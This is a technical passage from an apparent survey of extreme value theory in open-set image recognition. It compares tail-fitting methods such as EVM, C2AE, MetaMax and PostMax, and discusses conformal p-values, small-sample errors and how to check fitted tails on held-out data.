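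The boundary only separates the class from other known classes, so an input far from all the training data can still fall on the class's side. The W-SVM therefore includes another support vector machine for each class, trained only on that class's members. A class remains a candidate only if this one-class machine assigns the input at least a small probability. That probability declines with distance from the members, which makes it a compact abating probability like those in OpenMax's proof.

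The 2014 paper also introduced a test called OLETTER, which trains a classifier on 15 randomly chosen letters of the alphabet and gradually adds the other 11 as unknowns. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, repeated the test and plotted the W-SVM's F-measure against those of two simpler methods with calibrated probabilities. As unknown letters were added, the simpler methods' F-measures fell far more quickly than the W-SVM's.

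The rejection threshold on this test is calculated partly from the number of classes in the test set. It is 0 when the test set contains only the 15 known letters and about 0.07 when it contains all 26. An engineer would not know in advance how many unknown classes will turn up.

### Distances from each training point to other classes

The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) replaces the class average with many individual training points. For each training point $x_i$, Rudd and colleagues find the $\tau$ nearest points that belong to other classes and halve the distances to them. Each half-distance is a *margin*, the place where a boundary midway between the two points would fall. They fit a Weibull with shape $\kappa_i$ and scale $\lambda_i$ to these margins, and use it to estimate the probability that a new input $x'$ lies inside the margin:

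$$\Psi_i(x') = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i - x'\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right\}$$

Suppose the fit for one photograph of a wolf has shape 6 and scale 5. An input at distance 2 gets a probability of 0.996, one at distance 4 gets 0.77, and one at distance 6 gets 0.05. The score for the class "wolf" is the highest probability from any of its points, or the average of the highest few. The EVM assigns the input to the class with the highest score, or labels it "unknown" if that score is below a threshold.

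A class can therefore have any shape. For example, baseballs on desks and baseballs in flight can form two separate clusters, and the space between them need not belong to the class.

Keeping every training point would take a lot of memory and computation, so the EVM discards redundant ones. One point covers another of the same class if it gives the other a probability of at least 0.5. Finding the smallest set of points that covers the whole class is the set cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly. Rudd and colleagues use a standard approximation that repeatedly picks the point covering the most others. They call the selected points *extreme vectors*. A mislabelled image covers few members of its supposed class, so it enters the set late or never.

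The reduced set also lets the EVM add classes with little computation. The EVM fits new points against the existing extreme vectors and the rest of the new batch, and then repeats the reduction. On ImageNet, Rudd and colleagues went from 50 classes to 200, adding 50 at a time. At 200 classes, the EVM had kept 74,845 of 255,224 training points. They compared it with nearest non-outlier, a method that thresholds the distance to the nearest class mean. The EVM had higher accuracy and a higher F-measure in every combination of known and unknown classes. The two methods used different distances, because the EVM did poorly with Euclidean distance and nearest non-outlier rejected almost everything with cosine distance. On OLETTER, the EVM came close to the W-SVM while storing about a tenth as many points.

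Extreme value theory suits the EVM's data fairly well in one respect, because a fixed training point's distances to separately collected images are close to independent, unlike the scores of a single probe. But Rudd and colleagues derive the Weibull from the fact that distances cannot fall below zero, and a bound alone does not guarantee a Weibull limit. If there is a gap between two classes, the smallest possible margin is also well above zero, yet the fitted curve starts at zero. A large shape parameter can compensate for starting the curve too low, which may be why the fitted shapes were generally above 2.

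The tail size $\tau$ is the most important setting, and Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that the theory offers no principled way to choose it. Cross-validation selected 75 on OLETTER, or 0.5% of the training set, but 33,998 on ImageNet, about half of the first batch. They argue that comparing these fractions is misleading because the ImageNet features have 4,096 dimensions and the OLETTER features only 16. Dividing the tail size by the number of dimensions and the number of classes gives about 0.17 in both cases. However, the OLETTER figure counts all 26 letters. Counting only the 15 used for training gives 0.31, so the agreement is weak support for a general rule.

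### Distances to the training data itself

A more basic weakness of the EVM is that the region it accepts depends on where the other known classes lie. If the nearest other class were ten times farther from the wolf photograph, the scale would rise from 5 to 50, and an input at distance 20 would get a probability of 0.996. The model would then accept an input five times as far away as the one it gave 0.77, even though the wolf photographs had not changed.

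Edoardo Vignotto and Sebastian Engelke developed the two classifiers in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification – GPD and GEV Classifiers* (2018) in response to the EVM's failures on simple tasks. Both classifiers measure distances to the known data as a whole and ignore the gaps between known classes. They only decide whether an input is known, so a separate classifier has to assign its class.

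The GPD classifier fits a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) to the negated distances between a new input and its nearest training points, so that the smallest distances form the upper tail. The distances should extend down towards zero if the input lies among the training points, but they stop above zero if there is a gap around it.

The difference shows up in the tail index $\xi$. If the endpoint is fixed at a distance of zero, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\xi$ is the average of $\log(d/u)$ over the distances $d$ below the threshold $u$. For an input whose three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a threshold of 1, the estimate is −0.84. Adding a gap of 3 makes the distances 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8 and the threshold 4, which raises the estimate to −0.14. An estimate too close to zero is therefore evidence that the input is unknown.

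This contrast shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Where training points surround the input in $p$ dimensions, the number within a small distance $r$ grows like $r^p$, so $\xi$ is $-1/p$. In two dimensions $\xi$ is −0.5, but in a hundred it is −0.01, which is close to what a gap would produce. Deep features usually vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the problem may be milder in practice.

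The GEV classifier fits a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to the distance between each training point and its nearest neighbour. It rejects a new input if its nearest neighbour is improbably far away under that distribution. Vignotto and Engelke found both classifiers effective in simulations and on real data, including cases where the EVM failed.

### Errors in redrawing the image

A classifier's features need only contain what separates the known classes, so a method that relies on distances between features can miss other differences. C2AE therefore tests whether a network can reconstruct the input. Oza and Patel also doubted that a single score could both identify known classes and reject unknown ones, so they separated the two tasks.

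An encoder and a classifier are first trained in the usual way and frozen. A decoder is then trained to take the encoder's output and a class label, and to reproduce the input if the label is right or produce an image from a different class if it is wrong. A wrong label therefore leads to a poor reconstruction of the input.

At test time, the decoder reconstructs the picture under every known label. A picture of a known class should have a small error under its own label, whereas a picture of an unknown class should have a large error under every label. The system accepts the classifier's answer if the smallest error is below a threshold $t$.

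Two GPDs determine the threshold. One describes the upper tail of the errors under right labels (match errors), and the other the lower tail of the errors under wrong labels (non-match errors). Oza and Patel choose the $t$ that minimises the expected rate of mistakes,

$$(1-p_u)\,P(\text{match error} > t) + p_u\,P(\text{non-match error} < t)$$

where $p_u$ is the expected share of unknown inputs. Suppose that at one threshold 4% of match errors are too high and 10% of non-match errors are too low, and that at a slightly higher threshold the figures are 1% and 15%. If half of all inputs are unknown, the lower threshold is better, with 7% mistakes against 8%. If only a fifth are unknown, the higher one is better, with 3.8% against 5.2%. The user has to supply $p_u$, and no tail model can estimate it from the training data.

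The calculation uses errors under wrong labels in place of errors from real unknowns. Oza and Patel support this with histograms for photographs of house numbers, where the training errors under wrong labels resembled the test errors of unknown classes. To choose where each tail begins, they use the fact that the average excess of a GPD over a threshold changes linearly as the threshold rises. This is more principled than trying several tail sizes and keeping the best.

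Oza and Patel report significantly better results than earlier methods. In a comparison by Lyu and colleagues, C2AE has an AUROC of 0.922 on house numbers, 0.895 on CIFAR-10 and 0.748 on TinyImageNet, where three older methods are all below 0.60. The GPDs only set the threshold, which does not affect AUROC, so these figures are evidence only for the usefulness of the reconstruction errors.

### The scores of the runners-up

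MetaMax uses non-match scores, as the original 2011 test did. Lyu and colleagues wanted to avoid relying, as OpenMax does, on the few images farthest from a class mean, because those images might misrepresent the class when data are scarce. For each class, MetaMax fits a Weibull distribution to the highest logits of the other classes, so it doesn't need to store class means or compute distances.

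MetaMax revises a new input's activations much as OpenMax does, but it leaves the highest one unchanged, so only lower-ranked activations contribute to the "unknown" class. It rejects the input if that class has the highest probability.

MetaMax's published weight contains the same survival exponential as OpenMax's misprinted formula, although the text again refers to the distribution function. With the distribution function, runners-up that score unusually high for non-matches lose the most activation. Suppose the method revises ten classes, the top activation is 9, and weights fall by a tenth per rank, from 0.8 for the first runner-up to 0 for the last. If the first runner-up has an activation of 8 and a Weibull value of 1, it alone contributes 6.4 to "unknown", which is not enough for rejection. Nine runners-up with activations of 3 and Weibull values of 1 together contribute 10.8, and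 the system rejects the input. MetaMax therefore mainly detects inputs that moderately activate many classes.

Dropping the means removes OpenMax's defence against fooling images. The fooling pattern with activations (9, −4, 1) stood out only by its distance from the wolf average. In MetaMax, weak runners-up contribute little or no activation to "unknown", so the method still classifies the pattern as a wolf with high confidence. MetaMax did well on the unknown digits and photographs that Lyu and colleagues tested, but their comparison did not include fooling images.

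The models also don't match the scores they are applied to. The husky model describes the scores that other classes receive on pictures of huskies, but the published algorithm applies it to the husky score on a picture of something else. This should do little harm if non-match scores are similar for every class, but then a single shared model would work almost as well.

### Logits divided by feature magnitude

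PostMax is simpler than any of the class-by-class methods. Cruz and colleagues designed it for large pre-trained networks, and it needs neither class means nor examples of unknown inputs to fit its model:

1. Pass the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each, divide the largest logit by the length of the deep feature vector $\varphi$.
3. Fit one GPD to all these values, whatever the class.
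4. For a new input, compute the same ratio $\ell$ and look up the fitted distribution function $\Psi(\ell)$.
5. Accept the network's answer if $\Psi(\ell)$ reaches the threshold.

$$\ell = \frac{\max_c z_c}{\lVert \varphi \rVert}, \qquad p = \Psi(\ell)$$

Without a constant term, the logit of class $c$ is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the feature vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Dividing by the feature vector's length leaves only the weight vector's length and the cosine, so PostMax measures how closely the features point in the direction of the predicted class.

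The idea came from the features of ViT-H, a large image network. Cruz and colleagues compared 20 photographs of one ImageNet class with unknown images that the network had assigned to that class, 20 from each of five collections. The feature vectors had an average length of 3.48 for the known images and between 5.26 and 5.92 for the unknown collections. Dividing the logit by this length gave an average of 2.64 for the known images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for the unknown ones. Multiplying these averages suggests raw logits of about 9 for the known images and 8 to 10 for the unknown ones, so the logit alone would have been almost useless for telling them apart.

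In their main experiment, Cruz and colleagues tested PostMax on seven collections of unknown images, using two other networks pre-trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. PostMax did better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest logit and two recent out-of-distribution detectors on every collection. On the Hiera-H network, PostMax's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.92 for MSP. The gains in operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) over MSP ranged from 0.001 to 0.078. The smallest gain was on NINCO, whose curators checked every image for stray ImageNet objects.

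PostMax did worse than MSP on 21K-P Hard, a collection whose classes closely resemble known ones. When Cruz and colleagues chose the thresholds using easier unknown images, PostMax had an OOSA of 0.634 on Hiera-H, compared with 0.673 for MSP. PostMax still ranked the images better, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.73, but its threshold transferred poorly from easy unknowns to hard ones.

### What the GPD contributes to PostMax

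$\Psi(\ell)$ estimates a percentile, the share of correctly classified training images with a lower ratio, although Cruz and colleagues present the GPD as a way to turn logits into proper probabilities. A value of 0.3 does not mean that the answer has a 30% chance of being right, because even with a perfect fit, half of all correct training answers would have a value below 0.5. The percentile can help set a rejection threshold, since rejecting everything below 0.05 would discard about 5% of the correct answers, at least on the training images.

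The fitted curve also contributes nothing to the benchmark results. Like a single Weibull fitted to all the top softmax probabilities, it preserves the order of the inputs, apart from ties at 0 or 1. AUROC would therefore be the same without it. OOSA would also be unchanged, because a threshold chosen on validation data would move to the matching value of $\ell$. The gains over MSP come from dividing by the feature magnitude.

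PostMax fits the GPD to the ratios of all correctly classified training images and uses the smallest ratio as the threshold. Cruz and colleagues consider it an advantage that the user doesn't have to choose a tail size. But the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem applies only above a high threshold, and no ratio in this data lies below the one PostMax uses. The density of a GPD falls steadily, stays flat or rises steadily. If the ratios cluster around a typical value, as seems likely, no GPD can describe them all well. An engineer who wants accurate percentiles could calculate them directly from the ratios of the 1.28 million training images.

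### Why does dividing by the magnitude help?

According to Cruz and colleagues, PostMax works because unknown images have larger feature magnitudes in modern networks, which inflates their logits. This surprised them because earlier studies had found smaller magnitudes for unknown inputs. In their *Supplementary Material*, they point out that those studies used only a few classes. They suggest that in a network with many classes, small feature responses to an unknown image can add up to a strong response for some class. If a preliminary test shows smaller magnitudes for unknowns, they recommend multiplying by the magnitude instead of dividing. That test would need examples of unknown images, which PostMax otherwise uses only to set the threshold.

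Three of the four researchers behind PostMax revised this explanation a year later in *COSTARR* (2025), which finds no consistent pattern in the magnitudes. *COSTARR* cites an earlier plot in which some known classes had smaller magnitudes than the unknown inputs and others had larger ones, and calls the pattern reported for PostMax an accidental side effect.

*COSTARR* explains this by the weights in the final layer, where many features have a weight close to zero for a given class because they matter only for other classes. An unknown image may activate these features strongly. They barely affect the logit but lengthen the feature vector, so dividing the logit by that length recovers some of the information that the logit discards.

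An invented example with three features shows how the explanations differ. The predicted class has weights of 3, 0.1 and 0, so the last two features have little or no effect on its score.

| Input | Features | Logit | Magnitude | Logit ÷ magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 9.05 | 3.08 | 2.94 |
| Unknown, strong muted features | 3, 4, 2 | 9.40 | 5.39 | 1.75 |
| Unknown, weaker overall | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4.65 | 2.35 | 1.98 |
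| Unknown, faint copy of the class | 1.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.52 | 1.53 | 2.96 |

The input with strong muted features fits both accounts. Its magnitude is larger than the known input's because it activates features the class ignores. The weaker input has a smaller magnitude than the known one, but its ratio is clearly lower because too much of its magnitude comes from muted features. Unknown inputs therefore don't need larger magnitudes for PostMax to work. *COSTARR* goes too far in claiming that the division would worsen performance wherever unknown inputs have smaller magnitudes.

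The faint copy is the case where PostMax fails. Its features have almost the same proportions as the known input's, so the division removes the only sign that it is unfamiliar, which the raw logit would have shown.

Results from van den Bergh and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained networks from scratch on subsets of the ImageNet classes, and on their hardest test the unknown images had smaller magnitudes than the known ones. PostMax still produced some of the largest improvements. The best combination on that test, PostMax with a classifier that had an extra output for example unknowns, gained 8.3 percentage points over the baseline. Manuel Günther worked on both this study and PostMax, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but the finding contradicts the explanation he helped propose.

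PostMax did badly with training methods that deliberately shrink the feature vectors of example unknowns. When those examples resembled known classes, the vectors of the known classes shrank as well, a failure that van den Bergh and colleagues call *magnitude collapse*. With one such method, Objectosphere, PostMax scored 1.2 points below the baseline. Much of the information that separates known from unknown inputs in these networks is in the length of the feature vector, and PostMax removes it by dividing by that length.

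Whether unknown images have longer or shorter feature vectors probably depends on how the network learned its features. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies training objectives that rescale each projected feature vector to length 1 before computing the loss, so the loss does not directly push the vectors of known images to be longer or shorter than others. Cruz and colleagues' networks differ from those of van den Bergh and colleagues in architecture, training and number of classes, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

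*COSTARR*'s account is the more plausible of the two because it is consistent with both patterns of magnitude, but it is still a hypothesis about why PostMax works. The paper's experiments test a new score built from muted and unmuted features, and that score's success does not establish why PostMax works. A more direct test would divide the logit by the length of the muted features alone, which should preserve most of the improvement if the account is right.

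The methods fit their tail models to the following quantities:

| Method | Fitted quantity | Distribution | Scope of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-SVM | decision scores near the boundary | Weibull and reversed Weibull | per class |
| EVM | half-distances to the nearest points of other classes | Weibull | per training point |
| GPD classifier | distances from the input to its nearest training points | GPD | per input |
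| GEV classifier | distances between neighbouring training points | GEV | global |
| C2AE | reconstruction errors under right and wrong labels | two GPDs | global |
| MetaMax | highest non-match logits | Weibull | per class |
| PostMax | largest logit divided by feature magnitude | GPD | global |

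## Is the fitted tail sound?

A tail model turns a score or a distance into a probability. If a model of known inputs gives a probability of 0.001 that a distance exceeds some value, about one in 1,000 new known inputs should lie beyond that value. A monitor can rank inputs well even when its probabilities are inaccurate, but their accuracy matters when an engineer uses them to set a threshold or reads them as the chance that an answer is wrong.

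### Beyond the largest known score

The simplest alternative to a tail model is counting. Take $n$ known inputs that the network did not see in training, and give each an outlier score, such as its distance from the class mean. If $r$ of these calibration inputs score at least as high as a new input, the new input's *conformal p-value* is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

A monitor that rejects whenever $p \le 0.01$ rejects at most 1% of known inputs on average, whatever the score distribution, as long as new known inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs. But $p$ can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, a limitation that *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) acknowledges. With 99 calibration inputs the minimum is 0.01, so an input just beyond the farthest of them gets the same p-value as one a hundred times farther out.

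The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the actual rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the p-values of different test inputs are dependent because they share one calibration set, so an unlucky set affects every later decision.

A tail model has no such minimum. If a share $\zeta$ of known scores exceeds a threshold $u$, and the excesses follow a GPD, the chance of a score above $s$ is

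$$P(S > s) = \zeta\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{s-u}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration inputs exceed $u$, the scale $\beta$ is 1, and a new input scores 6 above $u$, higher than all the others. Its conformal p-value is 0.001. The GPD can give a much smaller value, but the result depends heavily on the tail index:

| Tail index $\xi$ | Estimated chance of a score this high |
|---|---|
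| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.00012 |
| 0.2 | 0.00097 |

With $\xi = -0.2$ the fitted distribution ends 5 above the threshold, so the new score is impossible under the model. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that data give no information about regions where there are none, so any guarantee there needs additional assumptions. Here we have to assume that the GPD still holds 6 above the threshold and that 50 points are enough to estimate its shape.

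Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, tested this kind of extrapolation on simulated data, where they knew the true distribution. They built prediction intervals from 1,000 to 10,000 calibration scores, with permitted failure rates from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 100,000. Counting gave infinitely wide intervals whenever the permitted rate was below $1/(n+1)$. A GPD fitted to the top 5% of scores always gave finite intervals, but with heavy-tailed data and small samples, these intervals failed more often than permitted at the lowest permitted rates. Replacing the GPD estimate with the upper end of its confidence interval mostly solved this, but the intervals were often wider than necessary. The most cautious version also had numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions with 1,000 scores.

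Many monitors don't need to extrapolate. With 1,224 held-out images of a class, counting can produce p-values as low as 0.0008, which is low enough for a monitor that may reject 1% or 5% of known inputs. Counting cannot reach the 2011 test's threshold of 1 in 100 million, because that test compares a top score with only a few dozen others.

### From a tail probability to the chance of error

Even a perfectly calibrated p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the input has a 1% chance of being known. Suppose a system flags every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less as unknown, and this catches half of the unknown inputs. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are unknown, the system flags 5 of them, along with about 10 of the 990 known inputs, so only 5 of about 15 flags are correct. If 500 of the inputs are unknown, it flags 250 of them and about 5 known inputs.

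Bayes' rule gives the corresponding result for accepted answers. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are unknown, $a$ the share of unknown inputs that the monitor accepts, and $c$ and $e$ the shares of known inputs that it accepts with a correct and an incorrect label. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi a + (1-\pi)e}{\pi a + (1-\pi)(c+e)}$$

Take a monitor that rejects exactly 5% of known inputs, as its tail model promises, and accepts 90% with the right label and 5% with the wrong one. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong still varies widely:

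| Share of inputs that are unknown | Monitor accepts 20% of unknowns | Monitor accepts 60% of unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 21.7% | 41.9% |

A model of known inputs can control $c+e$ but contains no information about $\pi$ or $a$. *Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) makes a similar point about an open-set method with fixed class centres. Its rule for choosing a threshold from known validation scores controls how many known inputs the system accepts, but does not directly control AUROC.

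The 2011 test has the opposite gap because it models non-match scores. It is designed to limit how many wrong answers are accepted, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the matcher fails. On FERET, where the matcher failed on 22% of probes, about 3% of accepted answers were wrong when the test accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. If the matcher failed on 90% of probes, as it might if most people passing the camera were not enrolled, half of the accepted answers would be wrong at the same error rates.

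### Too few points

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the GPD's tail index from $n$ excesses has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{n}}$$

provided that $\xi > -1/2$. For $\xi$ near 0, this is 0.07 with 200 points, 0.14 with 50 and 0.22 with 20. In the example with 50 excesses, values of −0.2 and 0.2 are therefore both within one and a half standard errors of 0.

OpenMax typically fits a two-parameter Weibull distribution to about 20 points per class. Because this is not a GPD fit, the standard error of 0.22 is only a guide, but it suggests that the shape of each class's tail is very uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta\xi$ between two classes' tails at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about $15.7/(\Delta\xi)^2$ excesses from each when $\xi$ is near 0. That is 393 for a difference of 0.2 and 1,570 for 0.1. With 20 points per class, the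 difference would have to be about 0.9 to be detected this reliably. Many of the differences in shape between OpenMax's class models could therefore be noise, although classes may still differ reliably in the scale of their distances.

Doing without a tail assumption takes even more data. Sharma and Mourya simulated scores between 0 and 1, with 30 known examples for each of four classes. They estimated that a threshold of 0.092 would accept 99% of known inputs, assuming that the scores' tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. A correction for sampling error that makes no such assumption raised the threshold to 1, which accepts everything. At 95% confidence, that correction would need about 18,400 examples per class to give a threshold below 1.

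Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, provides a practical example of how a small sample misleads. The study asks whether the tail index can distinguish language models whose average and tail-average toxicity are the same. Four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings. A classifier called Detoxify then gave each completion a probability of being toxic. Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

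1. their mean scores are equal within a set tolerance;
2. the averages of their worst tenth of scores are equal within a set tolerance;
3. each has at least 500 scores above the threshold;
4. a goodness-of-fit test does not reject the GPD for either model;
5. neither model's $\xi$ changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves by two percentiles in either direction.

The result counted as a finding only if the two values of $\xi$ also differed by more than 0.10 and their confidence intervals did not overlap.

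A pilot used only 2,000 prompts, which left 100 scores above the 95th percentile. Adding noise to the input of Qwen2.5-3B appeared to raise its $\xi$ by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, but the standard error of that difference was about 0.26, so the result was compatible with no change. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The goodness-of-fit test did not reject the GPD in any pilot condition, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. But with few points, such a test can miss a bad fit, and even a correct model can have badly estimated parameters.

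### Scores piled up at a bound

The $\xi$ estimates of about 0.9 in the full-size runs were misleading, because a positive $\xi$ implies a tail with no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 1. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four models' estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, and the goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for three of them. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, was −1.01, which makes the fitted tail practically uniform. Of its scores above that threshold, 14% were over 0.9. Detoxify scored a fictional threat, a complaint about a football club and a quoted argument all between 0.995 and 0.998.

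Zhou then refitted the GPD after a logit transform,

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which spreads out the crowded scores near 1. At the 99th percentile, $\xi$ now lay between −0.18 and 0 for all four models, and the goodness-of-fit test rejected none of the fits.

The false heavy tail comes from converting logits to probabilities. When $p$ is small, it is approximately $e^{\ell}$. If the upper tail of $\ell$ is exponential with scale $\beta$, the chance that $p$ exceeds $x$ falls like $x^{-1/\beta}$, a power law with $\xi = \beta$. A light tail in the logits therefore looks heavy in the probabilities until they approach 1. The mean toxicity score in the pilot was only about 0.003, so scores could be many times the mean and still show this effect.

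The evidence against the heavy tails is stronger than the evidence for the light ones. Only about 300 of the 30,000 scores lie above the 99th percentile, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's third check requires. A goodness-of-fit test with 300 points is also less likely to detect a poor fit than one with 1,500. Zhou acknowledges choosing the 99th percentile after seeing the results.

Softmax probabilities could produce the same illusion. For most known inputs, the top probability $y_c$ is close to 1, so the outlier score $1-y_c$ is close to 0, with much larger values for a few inputs. A GPD fitted to $1-y_c$ at a moderate threshold may then suggest a heavy tail that cannot exist. Applying the logit transform to the top probability gives

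$$\ln\frac{y_c}{1-y_c} = z_c - \ln\sum_{k \ne c} e^{z_k}$$

This is the top logit's lead over a smoothed maximum of the others. For the image with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the lead is 0.69. A low lead is the warning sign, so the monitor should fit the lower tail. Computing the lead directly from the logits avoids an infinite result when software rounds $y_c$ to 1.

Zhou's results do not show that softmax scores have light tails, because the study did not test image classifiers or recognition. The transform would not improve the AUROC or recover the common level of the logits. The results also have little relevance to OpenMax, which fits distances.

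Removing the bound does not guarantee a good fit either. Zhou rescored the same completions by how improbable their words were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for every model at all three thresholds. The extreme completions included code, website boilerplate and leftover formatting, so the tail mixed several kinds of text. A class's most distant photographs could similarly mix unusual viewpoints, cluttered scenes and wrong labels.

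### Limiting the shape in advance

When theory rules out some values of $\xi$, the fit can exclude them. Meivar and Avidan required $\xi \le 0$ in their image-search study because their similarity score, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, cannot exceed 1. This constraint is safer than choosing a Weibull in advance because it still allows the Gumbel case, which bounded scores can also produce.

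Each fit used about 200 scores, so the standard error of $\xi$ was about 0.07. The median estimates for the five networks were between −0.14 and −0.06, and the limit took effect for 10% to 30% of queries. Sampling error alone would push some estimates above 0, and the limit prevents those fits from predicting an impossible heavy tail.

A negative estimate can cause the opposite error by ending the fitted distribution too early. In 20% to 31% of fits, the endpoint lay below the score of the correct image, so the model assigned zero probability to any irrelevant image outranking it. Zero is reasonable when the correct image has a large lead but too confident when the lead is small. Fixing the endpoint at the known maximum of 1 did not work better. On a benchmark of landmark photographs, a Weibull tail with that endpoint had an average error of 0.012 in mean average precision, compared with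 0.008 for the GPD with a free endpoint and 0.038 for counting.

These averages are accurate, but the estimates for individual images have large errors. Where the sample was too small for counting, the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true probabilities was only about 0.4. The estimates were roughly right in the median, and averaging over about 6,000 correct images cancelled most of the errors. A monitor has to decide about one input at a time, so it can't rely on averaging to cancel them.

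### An unstable threshold

Engelke and colleagues explain that a lower threshold gives a less noisy but more biased estimate. Trying several thresholds and reporting the most interesting result is also risky.

Zhou's study compared all six pairs of models after the logit transform, at five thresholds from the 95th to the 99th percentile. One pair passed the first four checks, but only at the 97th percentile, where the models differed in $\xi$ by 0.139 and their confidence intervals did not overlap. The result failed the stability check because the estimate for one of the models, Qwen, changed too much at the neighbouring thresholds. Over a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17, larger than the apparent difference between the models.

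No pair passed every test, but this is weak evidence that tail shapes never differ. At the 99th percentile, only one pair matched closely enough in mean and tail average for a fair comparison. Its difference of 0.095 fell just short of the required 0.10, and in simulations Zhou's rule detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time.

Results can be much more stable across thresholds that lie far out in a very large sample. With 5 million irrelevant images, Meivar and Avidan's average error stayed between 0.006 and 0.009 whether they fitted the top 400 scores for each query or the top 40.

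Smaller samples gave larger errors, even with the same number of points in each fit. When Meivar and Avidan reduced the sample for one network from 50,000 images to 5,000, the error rose from 0.005 to 0.15, against a true value of 0.27. The top 200 scores make up 0.4% of the larger sample but 4% of the smaller one. The estimate of $\xi$ should be about as noisy in both cases, so much of the added error probably comes from starting the tail too low and extrapolating too far. The 2011 test has the same risk, because its tails contain 5% to 50% of the scores.

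### Dependent and mislabelled examples

The standard error is calculated as if the points were independent. If a class's 20 largest distances come from four bursts of five nearly identical photographs, they provide about as much information as four photographs, and the standard error is closer to 0.5 than to 0.22. Meivar and Avidan calculate that groups of $c$ near-duplicates leave the average rank of the correct image unchanged but multiply its variance by about $c$, though their collection behaved as if $c$ were close to 1.

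Changing conditions cause a different problem. Pasche and colleagues applied their method to daily flows of the river Aare in Bern, where melting snow and heavy rain make extreme flows more common in late spring and summer. Treating all calibration days alike would have mixed errors from very different seasons, so they gave more weight to days from the same part of the year. A camera that works by day and by night may need similar treatment.

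Mislabelled or unknown images in the calibration set usually make a monitor too lenient. Suppose 10 of 999 calibration images are unknowns and have the highest outlier scores. A new input that scores higher than every genuine known image, but lower than those 10, gets a p-value of 11/1,000, so a monitor with a 1% limit accepts it. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), contamination can instead increase false rejections if the outliers score lower than genuine known inputs.

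A tail model is more exposed to this problem because it uses only the extreme examples. Six contaminants in a class of 1,224 images make up 0.5% of the class, but if all six are among the 20 images farthest from the mean, they make up 30% of the data in OpenMax's fit. OpenMax excludes training images that the network misclassifies, which should remove many wrong labels, but not those that the network has learned to reproduce.

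### Checking the model on held-out data

An engineer can find many of these problems with known inputs alone:

1. **Set aside two groups of known inputs.** Use one to fit the tail and the other to test it, and train the network on neither. Keep near-duplicates in the same group. Training images are a poor substitute because a network usually fits them more closely than new images.
2. **Look at the largest outlier scores.** Inspect the inputs behind them for wrong labels and mixtures of different kinds of image. If probabilities crowd against 0 or 1, work with logits.
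3. **Vary the threshold.** Plot $\xi$ with its standard error over a range of thresholds chosen in advance. If the estimate keeps drifting by more than its standard error, don't extrapolate from it.
4. **Count the exceedances in the test group.** If the model gives a score a tail probability of 0.001, about 10 of 10,000 test inputs should exceed it. A count between 4 and 16 is unremarkable, whereas 20 or more would suggest that the fitted tail is too short. Repeat the count for separate classes and conditions where there are enough inputs.
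5. **Compare the result with counting.** If a conformal p-value can reach the required level, use it. Otherwise, set the threshold from the cautious end of a confidence interval rather than from the fitted curve itself.

The size of the test group limits what the fourth step can establish. Pasche and colleagues checked their river forecasts against 38 years of daily flows. They expected 2,776 days to exceed the 80% limit but only 1.4 to exceed the 99.99% limit, so the data tested the stricter limit weakly. Likewise, finding no exceedances among 10,000 independent inputs is compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, so it cannot confirm a tail probability of 1 in 100 million.

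## Results across datasets, tasks and scales

A monitor with a badly fitted tail can still rank inputs well, so only benchmarks can show how useful these methods are. Nearly all benchmarks measure how well a monitor rejects inputs from unknown classes. Detecting when the classifier mislabels an input from a known class is a separate task, and a method can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

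### The ordinary classifier as a rival

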